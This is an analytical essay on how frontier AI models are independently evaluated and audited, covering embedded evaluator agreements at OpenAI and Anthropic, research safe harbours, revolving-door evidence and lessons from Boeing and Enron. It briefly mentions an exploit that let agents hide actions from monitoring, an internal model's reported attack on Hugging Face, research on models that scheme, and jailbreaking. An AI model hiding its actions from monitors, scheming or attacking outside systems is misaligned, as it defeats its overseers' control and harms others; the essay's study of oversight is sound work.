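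Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an independent evaluator. OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessments and will use the findings to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator whose owners might sell to the company it examines has a much larger conflict of interest than any fee would create. Goodfire's reported refusal suggests that money isn't its owners' only concern, but OpenAI could make another offer.

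### Is there a good reason to give evaluators less access than employees?

Critics objected to the agreements within days. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also complained that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Those messages could matter a great deal to an investigation because they may show objections from engineers that don't appear in the safety document recording the company's decision.

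Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, so the critics are right that these terms do not meet Altman's promise. It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have kept the promise in full.

AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside them could take proprietary information to rivals, as CNA notes, and the risk is real. Employees can do the same by changing jobs, and developers accept that risk because they need employees. But an evaluator may work for several developers at once. If Fenwick spent the spring at Calder and the summer at its main competitor, its staff could unintentionally reveal Calder's training methods by asking well-informed questions.

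Security can justify limits on both access and publication. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Publishing the details before OpenAI fixed it could have helped someone use it. Giving more people access to sensitive systems also gives an attacker more people to deceive.

Staff privacy is one reason to be especially careful with Slack, because its messages may cover illness, pay and quarrels between colleagues as well as model safety. Legal risk may be another. California sued OpenAI at about the time of the agreements, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A company in that position would worry about an employee's casual remark appearing in a public report.

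These reasons justify some of the restrictions better than others. Calder could protect its secrets by having Fenwick work on Calder's own computers, as METR and Redwood did in the summer, and still let it read the relevant messages. It could protect privacy by giving Fenwick access only to the channels about Tern's training. Security is a reason for Calder to withhold the steps of an attack, but not the fact that Tern attempted one.

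Both Apollo and OpenAI seem to recognise this distinction, because OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact information just because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable but may be hard to enforce. Most unflattering evidence about an unreleased model is also confidential, so OpenAI would nearly always have a second, permitted reason to remove it. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is better than having no appeal, but the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation.

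An opinion article in the Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to leave out of the evaluator's report when publishing it in full might enable harm. The evaluator would still publish its conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. The reviewer would need to see the secret material, so the company would have one more possible source of leaks. But one reviewer is easier to vet than a team of evaluators, and would have no report of their own to defend.

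The same article says that Amodei has argued for letting evaluators publish key findings without the company's editorial control. If Anthropic's contracts give evaluators that right, they go further than OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, which bars publishing any results on internal-only models. Anthropic has also said that the Accenture evaluators it will pay will have employee-like access, so a paid evaluator at one company could have more access than an unpaid one at another.

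### Why evaluators accept these terms

Evaluators accept limited access partly because the alternative is often no access. Transluce says that working inside OpenAI will let its staff see information generally unavailable to outside evaluators. It regards the pilot as a first step, and Apollo called its own pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Both groups may be right that a company will trust them with more after a successful trial. OpenAI has already worked with Apollo on several studies, including one of training methods meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly working against their developers.

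Both also obtained the right to tell the public about the limits of their work. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers should be able to compare them with those of other evaluators that use it. Apollo calls this kind of openness "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement.

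By early December, Apollo was openly saying that OpenAI's limits were too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale added that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. This is fairly good evidence that Apollo will risk annoying OpenAI, even though it might hope to be invited back.

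An evaluator can disclose which records it was refused and still leave some readers misled. Suppose Fenwick asks for 12 sets of records, Calder refuses three, and Fenwick finds nothing alarming in the other nine. A careful reader will see that the refused records might contain evidence of a problem, but someone who reads only the headline will learn that independent evaluators examined Tern and found nothing alarming. Calder can repeat that sentence in its advertising. Fenwick would then have done more harm than good if the refused records did show a serious problem.

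Refusing might not help an evaluator acting alone either. If Fenwick turned Calder down, Calder could invite another evaluator with lower standards and still claim to have kept its pledge. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI was able to dictate different terms to each assessor, and separate negotiations favour the company most when it can replace an evaluator that refuses. Evaluators would have a stronger position if they all agreed not to work without a few minimum conditions, such as the right to publish a list of refused requests. Such an agreement would be easier to keep while few organisations have the skills to do the work, but it would fail as soon as one capable evaluator decided that poor access was better than none.

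### Research without the company's permission

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by testing a model without an invitation. A university team that buys an ordinary subscription to Tern chooses its own subject, takes as long as it likes and publishes what it finds. Calder also cannot select a team whose views suit it.

The company can still stop the work by closing the evaluator's account. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), the terms of service of leading AI developers prohibited outside research on safety and trustworthiness, which exposed researchers to bans or legal action. Researchers were not allowed to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (trick them into ignoring their safety rules) to assess threats to US national security. None of the seven major developers whose policies the brief reviewed offered comprehensive protection for this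 kind of work.

One proposal is for developers to adopt a safe harbour, a commitment to protect people who test AI systems in good faith. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one. Voluntary company policies, established rules for reporting flaws, and safeguards from the US Department of Justice already give similar protection to people who look for security flaws in ordinary software.

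Imagine a student persuades Tern to explain how to break into a hospital's network, and reports this to Calder. Without a safe harbour, Calder's automatic systems might ban her, and its lawyers could point out that she had broken the terms of service. A safe harbour would let her keep her account as long as she followed its rules, which might require her to attack only a simulated hospital and give Calder time to fix the fault before she published.

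The main difficulty is that a researcher's request can look exactly like a criminal's. If Calder had to tolerate every hacking request from someone who claimed to be doing research, criminals would make the same claim. Calder could ask researchers to register first, but then it would be choosing its evaluators again. An independent body could handle registration, or Calder could suspend suspicious accounts at once and restore them on appeal. Immediate suspension protects the public better in the short run but could interrupt honest research for weeks.

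Either companies or the law could provide a safe harbour, and the record of voluntary promises is a reason to prefer the law. In July 2023, many prominent AI companies committed at the White House to encouraging outsiders to find and report problems. More than a year later, Stanford HAI called their progress uneven. Some rewarded people who found security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety research or protected those who did it. A developer can also withdraw its promise after an embarrassing discovery, when researchers need the protection most.

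Even a strong legal safe harbour would not give outsiders access to the company's records. It would not have helped reveal how an internal OpenAI model was behaving before the attack on Hugging Face, because no outsider could use that model. It would work best for released models, where outside researchers could also check the work of embedded evaluators. Transluce can publish results only on released models, so other researchers could try to repeat some of its tests without an invitation from OpenAI.

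## Can overseers do without the industry's expertise and people?

Researchers who test a released model without an invitation still lack what its makers learned while building it. The few organisations that can afford to train a frontier model find out which training runs failed, what odd behaviour came before a fault and which tests the model learned to recognise. Much of this knowledge stays inside the company. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, warn that the organisations that learn most from inside access may have no incentive to share what they learn. Their examples are oil companies' research on climate change and the information that auditors withheld in the Enron scandal.

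Skilled people are scarce too. Stein and colleagues compared salaries to estimate how rare an auditor's skills are in different industries. Deep-learning engineers earned the most, at $150,000 to $182,000 depending on the salary website, ahead of engineers who work on aircraft or medical software.

An overseer that relies on a company's expertise may also adopt its view of which risks matter. Suppose Fenwick asks Calder's engineers how to test Tern. They explain which software brings out its best performance, and mention that hacking worries them most. Their advice is true and useful, so Fenwick spends most of its time on hacking. But nobody at Calder has considered that nurses might rely on Tern's wrong answers about drug doses, so the engineers don't mention that risk and Fenwick doesn't test for it.

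Something similar may happen at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. According to an article in ProMarket, the SEC's lawyers deal constantly with the lawyers who defend companies, but are unlikely to meet those who represent investors in private lawsuits, even when the SEC and the investors are pursuing the same company. The SEC's lawyers could therefore absorb the defence lawyers' hostility to private lawsuits without anyone paying or pressing them to. The article presents this as a possibility and does not measure the effect.

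People who support outside audits often take the overseer's competence for granted. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts on ways to reduce four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before a model's release would be effective. But the researchers assumed that the law would require the audits, that auditors would do them well, and that competent regulators would oversee them. The results therefore don't show how much an audit would achieve if the regulator had to ask the company what to look for.

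### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. The FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve some of the work on its behalf, but the manufacturer still pays them.

For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input and relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. The FAA left much of the work of approving the relevant safety assessment to authorised Boeing employees. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

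An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, described an early simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency.

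Another official inquiry, by a committee the Secretary of Transportation appointed, concluded in January 2020 that the FAA should keep delegating work to manufacturers and improve how it did so. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but restricted it through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturer employees who act for it, and a manufacturer that interferes with them faces penalties. The act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and limits what the FAA may delegate before it has reviewed a new design's critical features.

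The inquiries found two faults that need different remedies. If the FAA had paid the authorised employees itself, they would have had less reason to fear Boeing's managers. But an engineer on the FAA's payroll who didn't know that MCAS had become more powerful would still have approved the wrong assessment.

### Patent examiners and rating analysts who joined the other side

People often move between an overseer and the industry it oversees, a pattern known as the revolving door. A staff member who hopes for a job in the industry may start trying to please a future employer long before leaving.

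US patent examiners offer unusually good evidence, because each one makes many similar decisions with little supervision. They decide whether an invention deserves a patent, usually in correspondence with the inventor's law firm. Some examiners later join these firms, which pay much better. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

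The patent office assigns applications almost at random to the examiners in each specialist group, so an examiner can't pick the strongest ones from a favourite firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann also allowed for how generous each examiner was overall and how well each firm did across all examiners. Examiners still granted patents about 8.5 percentage points more often to the firm that later hired them, an increase of about 12.6%. The increase was as high as 17.6% in less strict versions of the comparison.

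An examiner might favour a firm because she admires its work, and later join it for the same reason. Several other results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation:

- Examiners were also lenient towards firms that did not hire them but had offices in the same postal district as the one that did. In the strictest comparison, these firms received patents about 5 percentage points more often.
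- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office were not.
- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and weaker in recessions.
- Later patents cited the favoured patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker inventions through.

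Credit rating analysts can also take jobs at companies they rate. According to The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy*, a Wall Street Journal count found that since January 2006, 82 analysts from Moody's, 24 from Fitch and 23 from Standard & Poor's had joined companies they had helped to rate. Moody's said its figure was too high because it had mistakenly reported everyone who went to a company the agency rated, not just those who had helped to rate it.

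Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, compared such analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, and these ratings became less informative, but they did not inflate the ratings of other companies they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

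### Government lawyers who became tougher

The hope of a later job can also make an overseer work harder. If a law firm wants to hire someone who knows how the SEC builds a case, an SEC lawyer can impress the firm by building strong cases. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 336 SEC lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms.

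A study of SEC lawyers measured their toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the charges named the company's chief executive. In cases that included damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won larger amounts than their colleagues. The two groups did not differ on the other two measures.

The pattern was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a firm with a typical amount of this work, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher chance of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher chance of charges against the chief executive. Tougher enforcement appeared only among lawyers who joined the specialist firms, and the results held after accounting for each lawyer's likelihood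 of leaving. Both findings make it less likely that the pattern arose because abler lawyers win more and also receive better offers.

Some outcomes were weaker, however, when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study also did not cover investigations that never led to a case. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before investigations reached litigation. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could do so more quietly by dropping an investigation than by losing in court.

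deHaan and colleagues also looked for the opposite problem, in which people who arrive from private firms bring the industry's sympathies with them. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, lawyers who had come from private firms got much the same results as the rest. Leaders may be another matter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) cites research suggesting that moves by the heads of SEC divisions may expose the agency to cultural biases.

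The patent and SEC findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether an examiner treated her future employer better than she treated other firms. deHaan and colleagues mainly asked whether lawyers who left were tougher than lawyers who stayed. The same person could be tough in general but lenient with a future employer. Work by the economist Kempf on analysts who rate heavily indebted companies is consistent with this. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, she found about as much favouritism towards future employers as in the other rating study, but also greater accuracy overall.

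This combination would be a particular problem in AI. If Fenwick's best tester hopes to join Calder's safety team, she has good reason to find faults that nobody else can, because Calder wants to hire people with that skill. But when she tests Tern, she also has a reason to leave the most embarrassing fault out of the public report. A patent examiner deals with hundreds of law firms, so favouring one affects a small share of her decisions. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator's likely future employers are the companies whose models she tests.

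### Would a ban leave too few evaluators?

People move in both directions between AI companies and their overseers. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. In April 2024 the US Department of Commerce named Paul Christiano, also formerly of OpenAI, head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. UK AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to direct its research.

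None of these moves is evidence that anyone distorted a finding. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect favouritism because they had a million decisions to compare, and AI evaluators have published far too few for a similar test.

The main argument against barring such people is that too few competent evaluators would remain. Suppose 100 people can examine Tern thoroughly, 60 of them have worked for a frontier developer, and 15 of those 60 worked for Calder. Banning all 60 would leave 40 people, while barring only Calder's former employees from examining Tern would leave 85. The broader ban might also remove the people who know best where a developer would hide a problem. The SEC evidence offers some support for letting them in, since the agency's recruits from private firms were no gentler than their colleagues.

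Restrictions on leaving for industry could also make recruitment harder. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results do not by themselves justify a cooling-off period, because talented people might never become examiners if they could not later take the jobs that suited them best. deHaan and colleagues expect that without a revolving door the SEC would have to pay more or would struggle to attract the best lawyers.

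Federal payroll records suggest that staff value the freedom to leave. Some US restrictions on later employment apply only to officials whose base salary exceeds a threshold. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found a significant cluster of employees just below it, as if people were giving up a pay rise to avoid the restrictions. But according to Drexel LeBow's summary of the research, also titled *Closing the Revolving Door*, tighter restrictions would reduce the supply of people willing to work in the public sector by only an estimated 0.14%, while removing the restrictions altogether would increase leniency by almost 3%.

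That estimate weakens the argument that any restriction would empty the public service. It is less reassuring for AI, because it averages over many federal jobs whose holders have much less to gain from leaving than AI specialists do. If an institute needed 20 specialists in training large models and lost five of them, the national average would hardly change.

### Which tasks to give to public bodies

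A government could depend less on borrowed experts by employing more of its own. Stein and colleagues studied where it would need them by comparing how nine industries divide auditing between public bodies and private firms. Eight are American: aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity in nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the European Union's system for large online platforms.

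For each industry, the study identifies who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work when failures could seriously harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking a company's claims was expensive, the evidence was sensitive, or a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies play a large part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

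Stein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each part of an AI audit. They want public bodies to help directly with testing a model for critical risks, such as threats to national security, when the tests require access to the model's internals or to sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision could check how a company is run, most of its security, and its model's scores on standard tests. In Calder's case, government staff would examine Tern's internals to find out whether it could help someone attack a hospital, and a private firm could check whether Calder follows its own risk procedures.

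This division relies on the study's stated assumption that an arrangement is likely to be effective when it suits the industry's conditions. The study looks at who audits each industry, not how well the audits work. The 737 MAX shows why this matters. Aviation is among the industries with the most public involvement, but the FAA relied on what Boeing's people told it about the most important system in the aircraft.

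### Why the estimates run to hundreds of staff

Stein and colleagues estimated how many people a public body would need by counting those who do comparable work in other industries. They scaled each count to the 2024 revenue of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. For aviation, they counted about 1,820 staff for an industry with $63 billion in revenue. That is 29 people per billion dollars, or roughly 720 for the generative AI industry.

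| US industry | Public staff doing comparable work | Staff if scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity in nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity in power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

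By one estimate, a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains risky and a few companies continue to dominate it. If AI turned out to be more like radio devices, fewer than 30 might be enough.

Stein and colleagues call the calculation a first, simplistic estimate, and the individual figures are sensitive to small errors. For example, the nuclear figure divides about 36 people by roughly half a billion dollars of revenue, so a small error in either number would move the result by hundreds. Revenue is also a poor measure of the amount of work. If AI companies earned ten times as much from the same number of models, the estimated number of auditors would also rise tenfold, though there would be no more models to test.

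The same study also estimates staffing from the work required, without using revenue. If the risks proved high, each of four demanding kinds of test could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month per model. The four are attacks by outside experts, attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its wider effects on society. A public body that examined 12 models a year, or one a month, would need 40 to 400 full-time staff for these tests alone.

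Most of these people would have to be specialists. More than 70% of the staff on the US Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams have technical roles, and Stein and colleagues expect AI to require a similar mix. They suggest that public bodies build expertise by doing audits themselves, and keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies for busy periods. Public bodies in aviation and health care learned on the job, gaining enough knowledge from continued access to companies' information to write standard guidelines. Private auditors could then take over some of the work.

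Stein and colleagues also propose that the most intensive tests might use a joint team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the AI company. This would bring in the company's knowledge quickly but recreate part of the arrangement that failed at Boeing. The officials would need to know enough to notice what the company's members had left out. If Calder's engineers said that a change to Tern's filter was minor, even a public body with an independent budget would have to take their word for it unless it had its own specialists to test Tern before and after the change.

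## Can conflict-of-interest rules make a company-paid auditor independent?

Private firms can often hire specialists faster than a government can, so many people who want outside audits of AI expect private auditors to do most of them. AI companies would then pay their own auditors, and supporters propose conflict-of-interest rules to keep those auditors honest. Such rules can remove several harmful ties, such as shares in the client and fees that depend on the result, but they do much less about an auditor's wish to be hired again.

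### The case for a private audit market

Tech Policy Press traces Germany's TÜV organisations, private inspectors whose work now ranges from vehicles to medical devices, to a steam boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. They had good reason to want strict inspections, since an explosion could wreck their own premises. Calder, the invented developer, has less reason to want them, because if someone used Tern to attack a hospital, the hospital would suffer most of the harm.

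Speed is probably the market's biggest advantage. If Calder wants to release Tern in six weeks, a private firm can start next Monday and recruit more testers if other developers want audits too. A public body might need a new budget first. Brundage and colleagues want both nonprofit and for-profit auditors, partly so that society doesn't have to rely on governments for all the skill and capacity. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and put the annual funding of UK AISI, one of the larger public bodies, at £66 million.

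Competition could also improve the tests. If several firms audit frontier models, one may notice a fault that the others' methods miss, and a mistake by one firm won't leave every model unchecked. Taxpayers pay nothing, because Calder pays the $500,000 for the audit and passes the cost on to its customers.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that outsiders can supply knowledge a developer lacks, especially in classified or highly specialised fields. But it reports that few organisations can do this work rigorously, and that results are hard to compare because the field has no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. This weakens the argument from competition, because if customers can't tell a good audit from a bad one, auditors will compete on things customers can see, such as price and speed.

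### Independent verification organisations

The best-known plan for such a market comes from Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman. As Scholl describes it, the government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes, such as how often a model may help with an attack, and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether AI systems meet them. A participating developer would pick a licensed IVO and, if its system passes, get partial protection from certain kinds of legal liability. An IVO could lose its licence if its clients fail to meet the standards.

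This protection could be worth more than the audit costs. Suppose Calder thinks there is a 2% chance each year that victims of an attack will sue it over Tern and win $100 million, an expected cost of $2 million a year. If certification halved the damages, Calder would save an expected $1 million a year, twice the price of the audit, so it would have reason to take part even if it expected to learn nothing.

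*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a similar plan. It would require companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator, so a developer could choose its regulator but could not go without one. These regulators could also impose meaningful penalties, and Scholl points out that Fathom's IVOs cannot. If Calder breaks a rule, its IVO can withdraw the certificate but then loses the client, whereas a regulator that can fine Calder can punish it and keep the business.

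In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want an IVO's finding to cover only a particular version of a system, used for stated purposes. A new version of Tern would need another review, so Calder could not use an old certificate to advertise a changed product. The IVO would also have more repeat business to lose, since a developer that updates its model often would hire a checker several times a year.

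The idea seems popular. In a Fathom poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, though Fathom was asking about its own proposal.

### What the safeguards remove and what they leave

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, RAND and AVERI, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. SecureBio, another founding member, says its practices for testing biological risks expand on AEF-1.

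AEF-1 prohibits payment from depending on an evaluation's results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also protects their freedom to choose their methods. Brundage and colleagues endorse these conditions and propose several more.

Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt. If Calder's auditor reveals that Calder supplies 40% of its income, readers can treat a favourable report with caution. But the auditor still needs the income, and readers can't tell how far to discount the report. They may also never see the relevant contract terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined 12 evaluation projects and had to judge their independence by visible signs because the contracts were confidential.

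Limits on shareholding work better, because a person who sells her shares no longer has that reason to protect their price. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them. This is a compromise, since many people who know how to test frontier models own shares in frontier companies, and a former employee may be unable to sell shares in a private company quickly. A good rule would also cover competitors, because a lead auditor could own shares in Calder's main rival, and those shares might rise if she wrote a harsh report on Tern.

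A cap on revenue from one client protects the auditor from ruin if that client leaves. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields usually set the danger level at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor needs at least seven clients to meet a 15% cap and at least ten to meet a 10% cap. An auditor that served only five frontier developers could not meet either limit, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of customer.

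Even a strict cap on the share of an audit firm's revenue that comes from one client can miss a conflict of interest within a single office. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a 10% cap would have allowed it. But Enron was one of the largest clients of Andersen's Houston office, and the partners there had far more to lose than the firm did. A cap for AI auditors should therefore apply to the office or team that does the work as well as to the whole firm.

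Cooling-off periods deal with jobs instead of fees. They stop a tester from moving to Calder the week after she approves Tern, or from auditing the filter she built at Calder last year. But they only delay the reward of a better-paid job. If Calder would pay her $200,000 a year more than her present employer, a one-year wait costs her $200,000, which she can make up in her second year there. Because experts are scarce, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of AI companies work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. They recognise that the lead auditor could then lead in name only, while a subcontractor does all the real work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings might help, and they cite evidence that signatures have improved financial audits.

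Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to keep a strict boundary between audits and other services, such as consulting. If Calder's auditor sells it only audits, Calder can't pressure the auditor by threatening to cancel a consulting contract, but it can still threaten not to renew the audit.

None of these rules stops Calder from hiring a different auditor next year. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026. They consider the evidence too limited to recommend a particular method. This admission deserves some weight because many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or insure against its risks, and would gain from a larger audit market.

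### What the law changed after Enron

Financial auditing is the longest test of conflict-of-interest rules. Enron collapsed in 2001, and the following year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still paid their auditors, but the act barred accounting firms from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal auditing and legal services. Firms could still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approved it.

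The act also gave that committee, made up of independent directors, the job of hiring, paying and supervising the auditor. This took those tasks away from the managers whose accounts the auditor was checking, but kept them inside the company. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. A firm must also wait a year before auditing a company that has hired a member of the firm's audit team as chief executive or finance chief.

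Researchers disagree about whether fees for other services had corrupted audits in the first place. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied financially distressed companies. An auditor that doubts whether a company will survive the next year is supposed to say so in its report. Such a warning frightens lenders and investors, so the company has reason to want it left out. The researchers found no significant link between the fees an auditor earned from other services and its willingness to give the warning. They concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and reputational damage outweighed the fees.

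Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), by contrast, found that companies that bought relatively more of these services from their auditors were more likely to report profits that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. These companies also made larger accounting adjustments of the kind that depend on managers' judgement. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) re-examined the question and found that much of the result depended on how researchers measured the fees and the adjustments.

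Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that had to correct their published accounts. Companies whose auditors had designed their financial information systems or done their internal auditing, both services Congress banned, were not consistently more likely to need a correction. Companies that had bought tax advice from their auditors were less likely to need one, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business. Fees for miscellaneous services were linked to more corrections.

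The studies partly disagree because they looked at different kinds of leniency. If a company goes bankrupt without a warning from its auditor, everyone can see the omission and the investors may sue. A generous accounting adjustment is much harder to spot. The judgement that Tern poses a "moderate" risk is more like the adjustment, so DeFond and colleagues' finding offers limited reassurance about AI. AI auditors also have less to fear from lawsuits at present, and work for far fewer clients.

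Less reassuringly, Causholli, Chambers and Payne found that worse audits were linked to the future fees auditors expected from other services. Banning those services removes that temptation, but an AI evaluator can be just as eager for its next evaluation contract.

The ban's own effect on audits is hard to measure because Congress tightened several rules at once, soon after Andersen's collapse had frightened the whole profession. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work and can punish them. Some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in, which allowed Lamoreaux (2016) to compare two groups of foreign auditors of US-listed companies, those the PCAOB could inspect and those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive, and they reported more weaknesses in their clients'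 financial controls. Countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that being open to inspection can make auditors stricter even when the client still pays them.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. Of their proposals, this one would probably do the most to reduce the influence of future contracts, because an auditor would have to weigh the risk of losing one client against the risk of losing its right to work. But the inspectors would need access to Tern or detailed records of the tests to judge an audit.

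Disclosure also makes research on fees possible. In 2001, US regulators began requiring listed companies to publish what they paid their auditors, and most of these studies relied on those figures. Nobody could do similar research on AI evaluators today, because too few contracts are public.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is a good test of these safeguards because the two firms do much other business together. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), staff at Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will try to make models misbehave, assess whether they are aligned, and test their safeguards. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, an average of at least $200 million a year, which few nonprofits could raise.

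Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a much larger commercial partnership with Accenture. The firms were setting up an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Anthropic's Claude models. About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, and tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Together, the firms would also sell a product to companies' technology chiefs, develop products for banks, hospitals and governments, and invest in a centre inside Accenture for designing new ones.

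If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe for hospitals, the report could hurt the hospital products that Accenture is developing with Anthropic. Losing the evaluation fee may be the smaller worry, because Accenture would lose sales if its customers stopped trusting Claude, even if Anthropic took the criticism well and renewed the contract.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they said embedded evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies or "have other significant commercial business with them". On any ordinary reading, Accenture does not meet the second condition.

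Accenture would easily pass a revenue cap, since its annual revenue is about $70 billion and even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be roughly 0.3% of that. Its subsidiary Faculty is far smaller, and the same sum could make it heavily dependent on Anthropic. As with Andersen's Houston office, the result depends on whether the cap applies to the whole firm or to the people doing the work.

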